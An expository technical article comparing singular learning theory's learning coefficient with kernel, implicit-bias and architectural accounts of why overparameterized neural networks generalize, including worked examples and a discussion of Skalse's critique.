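# Singular learning theory compared with kernel, implicit-bias and architecture-based explanations of generalization

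## What a theory of generalization has to explain

Generalization is a trained model's ability to predict well on data outside its training set. Neural networks generalize well on many tasks even though they often have far more parameters than training examples, and older statistical theory gave reasons to expect the opposite. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, explains this success by the shape of the region of parameter settings that fit the data almost perfectly. Kernel explanations start instead from the behaviour of very wide networks, implicit-bias explanations from the solutions that training methods tend to find, and architecture-based explanations from the structure that designers build into a network.

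### Loss, error and inductive bias

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. With weights w, it turns an input x into a prediction f(x; w). The network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, determines which functions the weights can produce. Training starts from initial weights, usually random, and an optimizer then changes them in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is large when predictions are bad. The usual optimizer is gradient descent, or a stochastic version that estimates each step from a small batch of examples.

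The training loss is the average loss over the n training examples, Lₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w)). The population loss L(w) is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody knows this distribution for a real task, so practitioners can't compute L(w) and instead measure the test error on examples held out from training. The standard set-up assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from the same distribution. How a network behaves on data from a different distribution is a separate and harder problem.

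When outputs are partly random, some of the population loss is unavoidable, because even predictions from the true distribution would sometimes be wrong. Generalization error is the amount by which the trained model's population loss exceeds this minimum. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed output, generalization error equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's, a standard measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree.

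Papers use "generalization error" for different quantities. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the difference between training and test error, which others call the generalization gap. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses it for the probability of misclassifying a new example. A model that guesses at random on both training and new examples has almost no generalization error in the first sense but a large one in the second, so two theories of "generalization" may explain different quantities.

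A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than training examples. Typically a vast number of weight settings then fit the training data perfectly, and Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that these settings give very different outputs on other inputs. The function a network learns therefore also depends on its inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data. Every learner has an inductive bias, but no learner does well on all problems. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recalls a "no-free-lunch" theorem, which states that for any learning algorithm there is some data distribution on which it will, with high probability, return a poor predictor.

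Zhang and colleagues made the problem of generalization pressing with a simple experiment. They trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. One was a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, with 1,649,402 parameters. With the usual aids to generalization switched off, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. The researchers then replaced the training labels with random ones and changed nothing else. The network again reached 100% on the training set but scored 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level.

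The same network, trained the same way, can therefore fit its training data perfectly and make either very good or worthless predictions. Statistical learning theory relates the generalization gap to capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a class has a uniform guarantee, one that holds for every data distribution, exactly when its capacity is finite, and the guarantee tightens as capacity falls. A network that memorizes 50,000 random labels has too much capacity for the guarantee to be informative at that sample size. Sterkenburg and colleagues correctly add that this refutes no theorem, because the guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, and a learner without one may still do well on the data it actually gets.

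### Two questions

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, distinguished two questions that people often treat as one, "the generalization puzzle". He did so in an exchange with Joar Skalse, a critic of what the theory's proponents claim for it.

A theory of generalization must first explain how an overparameterized model can generalize at all. The difficulty comes from rules that penalize every parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, a rule for choosing among statistical models, adds a penalty of ½ log n per parameter to a model's total training loss. For the Inception network above, the penalty is about 8.9 million. A model that gives each of the ten classes equal probability needs no parameters and has a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, about 115,000. The network's score is therefore more than seventy times worse than that of uniform guessing, although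 the network classifies 86% of new images correctly. The derivation of the criterion assumes plentiful data and a single, well-separated best setting of the parameters, and neither assumption holds here. Singular learning theory replaces the penalty per parameter with one based on the learning coefficient.

Parameter counts can also understate capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and infinite capacity. The first question also applies beyond neural networks. They report work by Mikhail Belkin and others in which kernel machines, a much older kind of model, fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. An answer to the first question describes what is possible for a broad class of models.

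Murfet's second question is why neural networks, among all possible overparameterized models, predict well on natural data such as photographs and text. For this question, the comparison between networks in Zhang and colleagues' table matters more than the random labels. They also trained a plain fully connected network, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, with three layers of 512 units and 1,735,178 parameters. Under the same conditions, it also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored only 52.39% on the test images.

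| Network on CIFAR10, no data augmentation or weight decay | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Both networks are overparameterized, they are nearly the same size, and both fit the training data completely. An explanation of how such models can generalize therefore applies to both, and leaves the 33-percentage-point difference in their test accuracy unexplained. Explicit penalties do not account for it either. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, raised the fully connected network to 53.35% and Inception to 86.03%. Murfet regards singular learning theory as close to settling how such models can generalize, subject to some open assumptions, but far from settling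 why one generalizes better than another.

### The standard of comparison

Three things separate the accounts: what a user has to supply, what comes out, and when the answer is available.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule, which includes the initialization and settings such as the step size. Researchers can inspect almost all of this, including every weight at every step, but nobody can write down the distribution behind data such as photographs or text. So the possible ingredients of a prediction are the target function (the true relation between input and output), the architecture, the initialization, the optimizer and the number of examples n. If a theory's prediction does not depend on one of these, such as the optimizer, the theory implies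 that changing it will not change the result, and an experiment can test that.

In the random-label experiment, networks with the same architecture, size and optimizer generalized on real data and memorized random labels, so no formula based on those ingredients alone can predict both outcomes correctly. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore requires a single theory to explain both memorization of a random dataset and generalization on a real one under an identical set-up. It also requires the theory to depend on the architecture and to predict a generalization gap that shrinks as the training set grows. Some published error bounds fail this last condition. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite work by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter in which such bounds rise with the size of the training set while the measured error falls.

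A theory of generalization may predict a number (the error at a given sample size n), a rate (how fast the error falls as n grows) or a ranking of models. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, error in practice often falls as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on the dataset and only weakly on the architecture. If so, a theory that predicts only the exponent can barely distinguish a convolutional network from a fully connected one on the same images, and it must also predict the constant that multiplies the power. Ranking models requires less than predicting their errors, but the ranking has to hold at the sample sizes people use, and a rate proved for very large n may not apply there.

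It matters when a theory's answer becomes available, because measuring a finished network is different from predicting how well it will generalize. Some quantities can be computed from the problem specification, some need the training data but no training run, and some need the trained weights. A quantity that needs the trained weights may still help explain why a network succeeded, but it can't help anyone choose an architecture before training, and it may only correlate with low test error rather than explain it.

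Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed that a good prediction of generalization error should follow the true error as the data, sample size, architecture and optimizer change, and should also be numerically close, quick to compute and rigorous. They tested their own bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. They judge that it meets the requirements on data, sample size, architecture and closeness but cannot account for differences between optimizers. A theory can fail one requirement and still be the best available guide on another, so a single verdict of "explains" or "does not explain" would leave out most of the information.

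Many explanations conclude that training prefers *simple* functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and say they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. Which functions count as simple also depends on the language chosen to describe them. Such explanations therefore need a further assumption about the world, that the target functions found in nature are simple in the same sense.

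### The four accounts

Singular learning theory treats a network as a Bayesian statistical model, which starts with a spread of plausible parameter settings and reweights them by how well they predicted the data. Its learning coefficient, which is smaller when nearly optimal settings are more plentiful, governs the expected generalization error when the training set is large. Levine notes that the results are exact for Bayesian learning and that the link to gradient descent is still open.

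Kernel theory starts with very wide networks. Under a common scaling of the initial weights, each weight barely moves during training, and the network behaves like a much simpler model with fixed features that the architecture determines. Simon and colleagues say the theory accurately predicts the simplified model's test error but often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

Implicit-bias explanations focus on which of the parameter settings that fit the data training reaches. Gradient descent reaches particular ones even when the loss has no explicit term favoring them. The textbook case is linear regression with more unknowns than examples, where gradient descent started from zero converges to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

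In architectural explanations, the bias comes from the network's design. In a convolutional layer, each output depends on only a small patch of the input, and the same weights process every patch. This suits photographs because an edge or a texture can appear anywhere. Networks with these restrictions are still very flexible, since Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks also fitted images made of random noise.

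The explanations overlap. The features in the kernel explanation come from the architecture, and a preference for small weights selects different functions in different architectures.

### The running example

A small problem allows a comparison of the four on equal terms. The input x is a list of 1,024 numbers, each an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The output y is another list of 1,024 numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of nine neighbouring inputs, with the same nine weights at every position, plus noise:

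yⱼ = c₋₄xⱼ₋₄ + … + c₀xⱼ + … + c₄xⱼ₊₄ + noise.

The list wraps around, so every output has a full window. This is a convolution with a filter of length 9. Its matrix W₀ has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 entries. At most 9,216 of them are nonzero, and those take at most nine distinct values.

The learner receives n pairs (x, y) and is told that the output is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². It is not told that the map is a convolution, how long the filter is, what the nine weights are, or that neighbouring positions are related. The target is realizable for any architecture that can produce an arbitrary 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the target exactly. If the learner settles on a matrix W, its generalization error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and W₀, divided by 2σ².

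Suppose n = 100. The data then contain 102,400 output numbers, while the matrix has 1,048,576 unknown entries. Each row has 1,024 unknowns and 100 equations, which leaves 924 free dimensions, so a learner with no further restriction can match every output exactly, including the noise. On average, about nine tenths of a new input's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the span of the training inputs. Two matrices that fit the data equally well can differ by any amount in those directions, so the predictions there depend only on inductive bias.

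## The learning coefficient and what it predicts about test error

The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of parameter settings with loss close to the minimum shrinks as the allowed gap from the minimum decreases. A theorem in singular learning theory relates this rate to the expected test error of a Bayesian learner. The theorem applies to Bayesian prediction with large samples, and both restrictions matter for trained networks.

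### Volume near the minimum

Let w₀ be a parameter setting with the lowest population loss the model can reach, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss of any other setting. When the target is realizable and the loss is the negative log-probability, K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the one that w gives. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of settings with K(w) < ε. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, define the learning coefficient by the way this volume shrinks:

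V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity, a whole number of at least 1. The power of ε sets the main rate, and the logarithm corrects it. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits of information to single out the settings that remain. A small λ means the volume of good settings shrinks slowly as the tolerance falls.

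A model is regular when different parameter settings give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the predictions, is invertible. In a regular model with d parameters, K(w) is close to a sum of d squares near its single minimum. The set K(w) < ε is then an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. This is why 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters.

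Neural networks are singular models. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that such rescalings make the Fisher information matrix of any nontrivial ReLU network non-invertible. When the target is realizable, the learning coefficient λ of a singular model is at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters.

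The smallest interesting case has two parameters, with K(w) = w₁²w₂² on the unit square. Up to a constant, this is the excess loss of the model y = w₁w₂x + noise when the true output is pure noise. The condition K(w) < ε means w₁w₂ < √ε. If w₁ is below √ε, every w₂ qualifies, which gives an area of √ε. If w₁ lies between √ε and 1, w₂ must be below √ε/w₁, and integrating that over w₁ gives √ε log(1/√ε). The total is

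V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½(−log ε)) ≈ ½ ε^(1/2) (−log ε),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the regular loss w₁² + w₂² on the same square, the set is a quarter of a disc with area πε/4, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

| Tolerance ε | Area where w₁²w₂² < ε | Area where w₁² + w₂² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.330 | 0.00785 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0561 | 0.0000785 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00791 | 0.000000785 |

The two losses have the same number of parameters, but the volume of parameter space where the loss is within one millionth of its minimum is about 10,000 times larger for the singular loss than for the regular one.

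Murfet and colleagues use an equivalent definition that is often easier to calculate with. They extend the function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is a probability density over settings, to complex z. Its largest pole, the largest z at which it becomes infinite, is −λ, and the order of that pole is m. With K(w) = w₁²w₂² and a uniform φ on the unit square, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order two at −1/2.

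### Free energy and the λ/n law

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), a density that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to the n training examples:

Fₙ = −log ∫ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) φ(w) dw.

Watanabe proved that for large n

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

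a formula that *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates in this form. The proof requires K(w) to be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. It also requires a variance condition: near the optimum, the average squared log-ratio between the predictions of w₀ and w must be at most a constant times K(w).

The λ log n term comes from the volume. If we ignore random fluctuations, which the proof has to handle, each setting w contributes e^(−nLₙ(w₀)) e^(−nK(w)) to the integral. The second factor is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to zero where K(w) is well above it. The integral is therefore about e^(−nLₙ(w₀)) V(1/n), where V is the volume weighted by the prior. Since V(1/n) is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

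For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, so λ log n equals the Bayesian information criterion's penalty of ½ log n per parameter. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has d/2 ≈ 825,000, and that penalty gave it a far worse score than uniform guessing. If its best setting had zero loss on the 50,000 images, the singular formula would give it a better score than uniform guessing as long as λ was below 115,000 / log 50,000, or about 10,600, which is 1.3% of d/2. Nobody has calculated λ for this network, and Furman and Lau write that no one has derived it for any deep nonlinear network.

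The free energy formula leads to a prediction about error. The difference Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ is minus the log-probability that the learner, after n examples, gives to the next one. Its average is the unavoidable loss S plus the expected generalization error E[Gₙ]. In the realizable case the first term of the formula grows by S per example on average, which leaves

E[Gₙ] ≈ λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

This is only a sketch, since the bounded term could change by more than λ/n from one sample size to the next. The full proof rules that out. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives the next term as −(m − 1)/(n log n), so a higher multiplicity lowers the error slightly.

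Gₙ is the error of the Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability (their probability after seeing the data). In a regular model, the error of least squares has the same leading term, λ/n, so the running example can show how large n must be for λ/n to be accurate. A learner with an unrestricted 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 parameters and λ = 524,288. For n above 1,025, the expected error of least squares is exactly 524,288/(n − 1,025), which is about 1% above λ/n at n = 100,000 and twice λ/n at n = 2,050. At n = 100, the training inputs leave 924 of the 1,024 directions in each row undetermined. The Bayesian predictions in those directions come from the prior, so λ/n does not describe the error.

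### When the truth lies outside the model

No network reproduces the distribution of photographs or text exactly. The setting w₀ then gives the nearest model, and *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) describes how the theory measures K(w) relative to that model in place of the truth. Let K₀ be the remaining divergence from the truth to the nearest model. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) gives the averages as

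E[Fₙ] = n(S + K₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

E[Gₙ] = K₀ + λ/n + smaller terms.

More data shrinks the second part of the error toward zero but doesn't change K₀. The same work gives the Bayesian learner's expected training error, measured above S, as K₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n. The singular fluctuation ν depends on how much the log-probability of each training example varies across the posterior. Subtracting the expected training error from the expected generalization error leaves a gap of 2ν/n, so the learning coefficient λ affects the generalization error but cancels out of the gap.

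The variance condition is harder to satisfy here. If two parameter settings are both as close to the truth as the model can get but make different predictions, K is zero at both while the log-ratio between their predictions is not, so no constant satisfies the condition. A network too small for its task could easily have several such settings.

Murfet and colleagues list unrealizable truths as an open problem and point to the power laws that researchers find when they train language models on more data. The exponents of these laws depend on the dataset, whereas the formula fixes the exponent at 1. The formula may still hold at sample sizes larger than anyone uses, but then it does not describe the measured curves.

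### What the coefficient depends on

Murfet and colleagues treat λ as a property of a triplet of model, truth and prior, where the truth is the distribution of the output given the input. The distribution of the inputs also matters, because K(w) is an average over inputs. A small linear network shows how much each part affects λ. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, and computes y = u(v·x), where v holds the two incoming weights and u the two outgoing ones. The inputs are independent standard normals and the noise is Gaussian. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2.

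If the true output is zero, K(w) is proportional to |u|²|v|², and λ = 1. If the true map is some nonzero u₀(v₀·x), the settings that reproduce it form a curve, because scaling u up and v down by the same factor leaves the map unchanged. The other three directions change the function, so λ = 3/2. If the two inputs are always equal, only the sum of the two incoming weights matters, and λ for a nonzero target falls from 3/2 to 1. The architecture is the same in all three cases, so we can't say that it has a low learning coefficient without specifying the target and the inputs.

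Murfet and colleagues tested whether λ depends on the true function in a nonlinear network with two inputs, five ReLU hidden units and 21 parameters. They built targets from three, four and five such units and estimated λ by sampling with n = 1,000. The estimates rose as predicted, from 0.526 to 0.540 to 0.555, but this is weak support because the first increase is only half the standard deviation of the estimates. The estimate for the five-unit target also can't be right. Each unit puts its own crease in the function, so 16 independent parameter directions change the function to first order. The loss grows at least quadratically along these directions, so λ must be at least 8. The researchers noticed this conflict and concluded that the loss isn't quadratic near its minimum. A more likely reason is that the sampling was too coarse, at that sample size, to resolve the region around the true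 parameters.

If the prior is positive and finite on the set of optimal settings, it does not affect the leading terms of the free energy. It affects only the constant c, which enters the bounded part. A prior that is zero on that set changes λ. For K(w) = w², λ is 1/2 under a uniform prior and 3/2 under a prior proportional to w². The bounded part can also be large at realistic sample sizes, as the undetermined directions in the running example show.

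No term in the free energy depends on the initialization or the optimizer, because the free energy integrates over all parameter settings instead of following a training path. This is correct by construction for a Bayesian learner, but for a trained network it implies that neither affects test error, which can be false.

### The coefficient of one trained solution

Training ends at one point w*, but the global coefficient describes the whole parameter space. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) uses the same definition but counts only settings in a small neighbourhood of w*. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the coefficient of a region is the smallest local coefficient inside it. The global λ is therefore the minimum over all the optimal settings.

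Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give a family of linear networks whose local learning coefficients can be calculated. One has three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, hence 26 weights and d/2 = 13. The target copies the first input to the first output and sets the other nine outputs to zero, which takes only one hidden unit. The second unit has no effect if its incoming weights, its outgoing weights or both are zero. If its incoming weights are zero and an outgoing weight is 1, the local coefficient is 7. If its outgoing weights are zero and an incoming weight is 1, any change to the ten outgoing weights alters the function, and the coefficient is 10.5. If both sets are zero, it is 7 again. All three settings compute the same function and so have the same test error, but their local coefficients are not all equal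 because the coefficient also depends on how the function changes at nearby weights.

In the Bayesian theory, the posterior favors the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy. For n training examples, a region's free energy is approximately n times its lowest loss plus its learning coefficient λ times log n. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher per example than region B, and a coefficient lower by 10. Region A is preferred as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which holds up to about n = 9,100, and B is preferred beyond that. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet described such jumps between regions as the main difference between learning in singular and regular models. If a model has many regions like these, the coefficient of the preferred region rises with n, and test error may fall more slowly than 1/n over a long range of n.

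Researchers estimate λ(w*) by sampling. Suppose that a sampler visits settings near w* with probability proportional to e^(−βnK(w)), where β is an inverse temperature that controls how far it strays. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss of the samples is λ/(βn). Rearranging gives the estimator

λ̂(w*) = nβ (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch of data, adds Gaussian noise and pulls the weights back toward w*. The pull keeps the samples near w*, and the user chooses its strength. Using batches instead of the full dataset reduces computation, but the samples may be biased.

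Furman and Lau tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinearity between them. The network computes a linear function, but its loss as a function of the separate matrices is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi derived the exact λ for these networks in 2024. Furman and Lau generated networks of random depth and width, and the estimates tracked the exact values up to about 100 million parameters. However, the exact values are global coefficients, while the estimator measures the local coefficient at a randomly chosen optimum. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but did not know whether they were.

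A later benchmark, *From Global to Local* (2025), addresses this by constructing deep linear networks at points where the local learning coefficient can be calculated. These points can be constructed for networks with up to roughly 100 million parameters, but at generic points the calculation is feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, as the RMSProp and Adam optimizers do, gave the best estimates.

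Another advantage of the estimator is that the quantity it estimates, the local learning coefficient, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Researchers often measure how flat a minimum is using the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. These eigenvalues change when a ReLU unit's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function the same. Furman and Lau found that the estimates were also stable under such rescaling, once they adjusted the sampler's step for each weight.

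For nonlinear networks, there is no exact value to compare the estimates with. Furman and Lau found that the faster sampler agreed with a more careful one that uses all the data at every step in a small ReLU network, but this doesn't show that either is accurate. Murfet told Filan that deep linear networks are less degenerate than real ones. He said of the estimates' accuracy for language models, "We have basically no idea about that". He trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value.

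### From the posterior to a single training run

The λ/n law describes the error of predictions averaged over the posterior, an average that nobody can compute for a large network. Practitioners instead test the single parameter setting at which a training run ended. As Murfet and colleagues explain, this difference affects the leading term of the error in singular models but not in regular ones. In a singular model, the setting that maximizes the probability of the data has an expected error of the form C/n, where C is the maximum of a certain random process and is generally larger than λ. Even the setting found by a perfect optimizer would therefore generally have a higher expected error than the posterior average.

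They measured the difference in small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They trained each network, froze the early layers and replaced the last one or two layers with an average over posterior samples. They then fitted the slope of test error against 1/n, which should be λ for the Bayesian predictor. With one early hidden layer and a ReLU unit in the final block, the trained network had a slope of 5.34, and averaging over the last layer alone reduced it to 3.15. When they trained on small batches instead of the full dataset, the trained network's slope rose to 35.6. Part of that increase may come from the random choice of true network, but the Bayesian formula doesn't account for any effect of the optimizer.

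With enough data, the posterior concentrates on optimal settings with the smallest local λ, but no theorem shows that gradient descent does the same. Several researchers have argued that the noise from small batches makes stochastic gradient descent behave roughly like a sampler from the posterior. Murfet thinks the relation is too difficult to work out quickly. He told Filan that the theories could still be connected if the endpoints of many training runs were distributed like posterior samples, but that nobody has shown this. In the Bayesian formula, n counts independent examples and does not correspond to a fixed number of training steps, so it is unclear which n a given point in training should be compared with.

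### Bounds without Bayesian learning

Muta and Imaizumi prove two results about the local coefficient that involve no prior and no posterior. Their first theorem concerns the Hessian of the population loss at a local minimum w*. The rank of this matrix counts the directions in which the loss rises quadratically. If the loss is an analytic function of the data and the parameters, then

rank of the Hessian at w* ≤ 2λ(w*).

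The proof changes coordinates so that the loss near w* becomes a sum of r squares, where r is the rank, plus a nonnegative remainder that depends only on the other directions. Dropping the remainder cannot shrink the set of near-optimal settings, so it cannot raise the coefficient. The r squares alone have a coefficient of r/2, so λ(w*) is at least r/2. It exceeds r/2 when the other directions also raise the loss, but more slowly than a square. In the 26-weight network with both sets of weights at zero, the rank is 12 and 2λ is 14.

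The second theorem bounds a covering number, the smallest number of functions needed to have one within distance τ of every function in a given set. Here the set contains the loss functions for all settings within a distance δ of a global minimum w₀. The theorem needs two more assumptions. The target must be realizable, and at every global minimum a constant multiple of the Hessian must bound the covariance of the loss gradients. The negative log-probability loss satisfies the second assumption automatically. Under these conditions, for every τ above a floor of Cδ², the covering number is at most

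(1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ(w₀)),

where L and C are constants that depend on the model and on w₀. The total number of parameters does not appear in the exponent. Within the neighbourhood, directions outside the Hessian's range change the loss by at most about Cδ², and this is why the bound starts only above that floor.

This gives a bound on test error. With probability at least 1 − e^(−nη²/(2B²)), every setting in the neighbourhood has a population loss of at most its training loss plus 96√(2λ(w₀)LB/n) + Cδ² + η, where B bounds the loss in that neighbourhood and η > 0 is a margin the user chooses. The bound applies to the result of any training method, including gradient descent, if that result is close enough to a global minimum of the population loss, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

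The bound is too loose to predict actual errors. It is informative only when it is below B, which requires more than 18,432λ examples if L equals B, or about 129,000 for the 26-weight network with λ = 7. The bound also falls as 1/√n, more slowly than λ/n, and its Cδ² term doesn't shrink with more data. It gives different limits for the three settings of that network that compute the same function, even though their test errors are identical.

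The proof also weakens the case for λ in particular. Muta and Imaizumi first obtain the covering bound with the Hessian rank as its exponent, then use their first theorem to replace the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. The rank therefore gives a bound at least as tight, and the guarantee doesn't use the additional information in λ about slower growth in the remaining directions. They argue that λ is useful in practice because the Hessian of a real network has many eigenvalues near zero, which makes its rank hard to determine, and an estimate of 2λ suggests how many eigenvalues to count.

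In experiments on small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, 2λ̂ was roughly above the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuation. Experiments on ReLU networks, which violate the assumption that the loss is analytic, did not clearly support this bound.

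## Whether a low learning coefficient counts as an explanation

A low learning coefficient implies a low Bayesian generalization error when the sample is large, and some writers conclude that neural networks predict well because they are singular. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives singularity as the reason classical bounds fail to explain how well networks generalize. Joar Skalse challenged that inference in a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, and several people who work on the theory answered him in the comments. Neither side disputes Watanabe's theorems, but they disagree about what the theorems explain.

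### Skalse's argument

Skalse objected to a chain of inferences in introductory writing about the theory. In one post, Jesse Hoogland argued that complex singularities mean fewer effective parameters, that fewer effective parameters mean simpler functions, and that simpler functions generalize better. Skalse accepts that singularities reduce the effective number of parameters but denies that this makes the learned function simpler.

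His argument starts from the fact that the theorems are not specific to neural networks. They hold for any Bayesian learner that has an analytic loss and meets the theory's other conditions. He claims that some of these learners prefer functions that predict badly on the problems people care about, and he constructs one. If he is right, a learner can meet the theorems' conditions and still generalize badly from a modest amount of data, so the fact that networks meet them cannot explain why networks do well. The explanation also needs the premise that, in networks, the regions with low λ contain functions that suit natural data.

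The restriction to modest amounts of data is essential because, when the target is realizable, λ/n goes to zero for every such learner, including the badly biased one. Skalse thinks classical theory already covers that case. It guarantees that a classifier that minimizes training error over a class of finite capacity d will come within ε of the best classifier in the class after roughly d/ε² examples. When a commenter objected that such bounds are far looser than the errors networks achieve, Skalse limited his claim to samples large enough that the inductive bias no longer matters. Even for such samples he undervalues λ, because λ/n gives the leading term of the actual error, not just a worst-case bound.

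### A learner that prefers x⁴

Skalse's learner has 15 weights and represents polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, and the constant term is a product of five. The learner sees one example, the point (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all pass through it. Skalse takes the constant to be the best guess because it is the simplest, but this learner prefers x⁴. (His first version listed the weights in the opposite order, which favored the constant. He corrected it when a commenter noticed.)

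The preference arises because a product of five numbers is close to zero whenever any one of them is, so random weights often give a constant term near 0 and seldom give one near 1. Suppose the prior draws each weight uniformly from −2 to 2, and call a polynomial close to a target if each of its five coefficients is within 0.1 of the target's. A single weight has a 5% chance of landing within 0.1 of 0 and the same chance of landing within 0.1 of 1. A product of five weights lands within 0.1 of 0 about 32% of the time and within 0.1 of 1 about 1.9% of the time. The prior therefore gives polynomials close to x⁴ about 17 times as much probability as polynomials close to the constant 1. The data point barely changes this ratio, because both functions fit it.

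| True function | Prior probability of a polynomial close to it, per million | Learning coefficient λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 88.7 | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 26.2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 12.8 | 5/2 | 9 |
| x | 7.8 | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5/2 | 7 |

Skalse attributes the preference to λ and states that x⁴ has the lowest value, but the third column shows that this is a mistake. If the inputs take at least five different values, the excess loss near the truth grows like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own weights, so the exponents add. A coefficient whose true value is not zero contributes 1/2. A product of k weights whose true value is zero also contributes 1/2, as w₁²w₂² did in the two-parameter example, and adds k − 1 to the multiplicity. The total is 5/2 for every polynomial the learner can represent, and the predicted error is 2.5/n,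 the same as for ordinary regression with five coefficients. If instead the input is always x = 1, a change in θ₁ alone always changes the prediction, so λ is 1/2 at every solution and again does not distinguish the five functions.

The corrected example supports Skalse's conclusion better than his own reasoning did. Reversing the order of the weights makes the constant term a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ a product of five. The new learner is biased toward the constant over x⁴ by the same factor of 17, and its λ is still 5/2 for every polynomial, so the two learners have the same learning coefficients but opposite inductive biases.

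A small change produces a learner in which the more complicated function has the lower λ. Take f(x) = ax² + b(1 + cx), with three weights. If the true function is x², then b must be zero and c has no effect, so λ = 1. If the true function is the constant 1, the data determine all three weights and λ = 3/2. Swapping 1 and x² in the formula gives a learner with the opposite ranking, and Watanabe's theorems hold for both learners.

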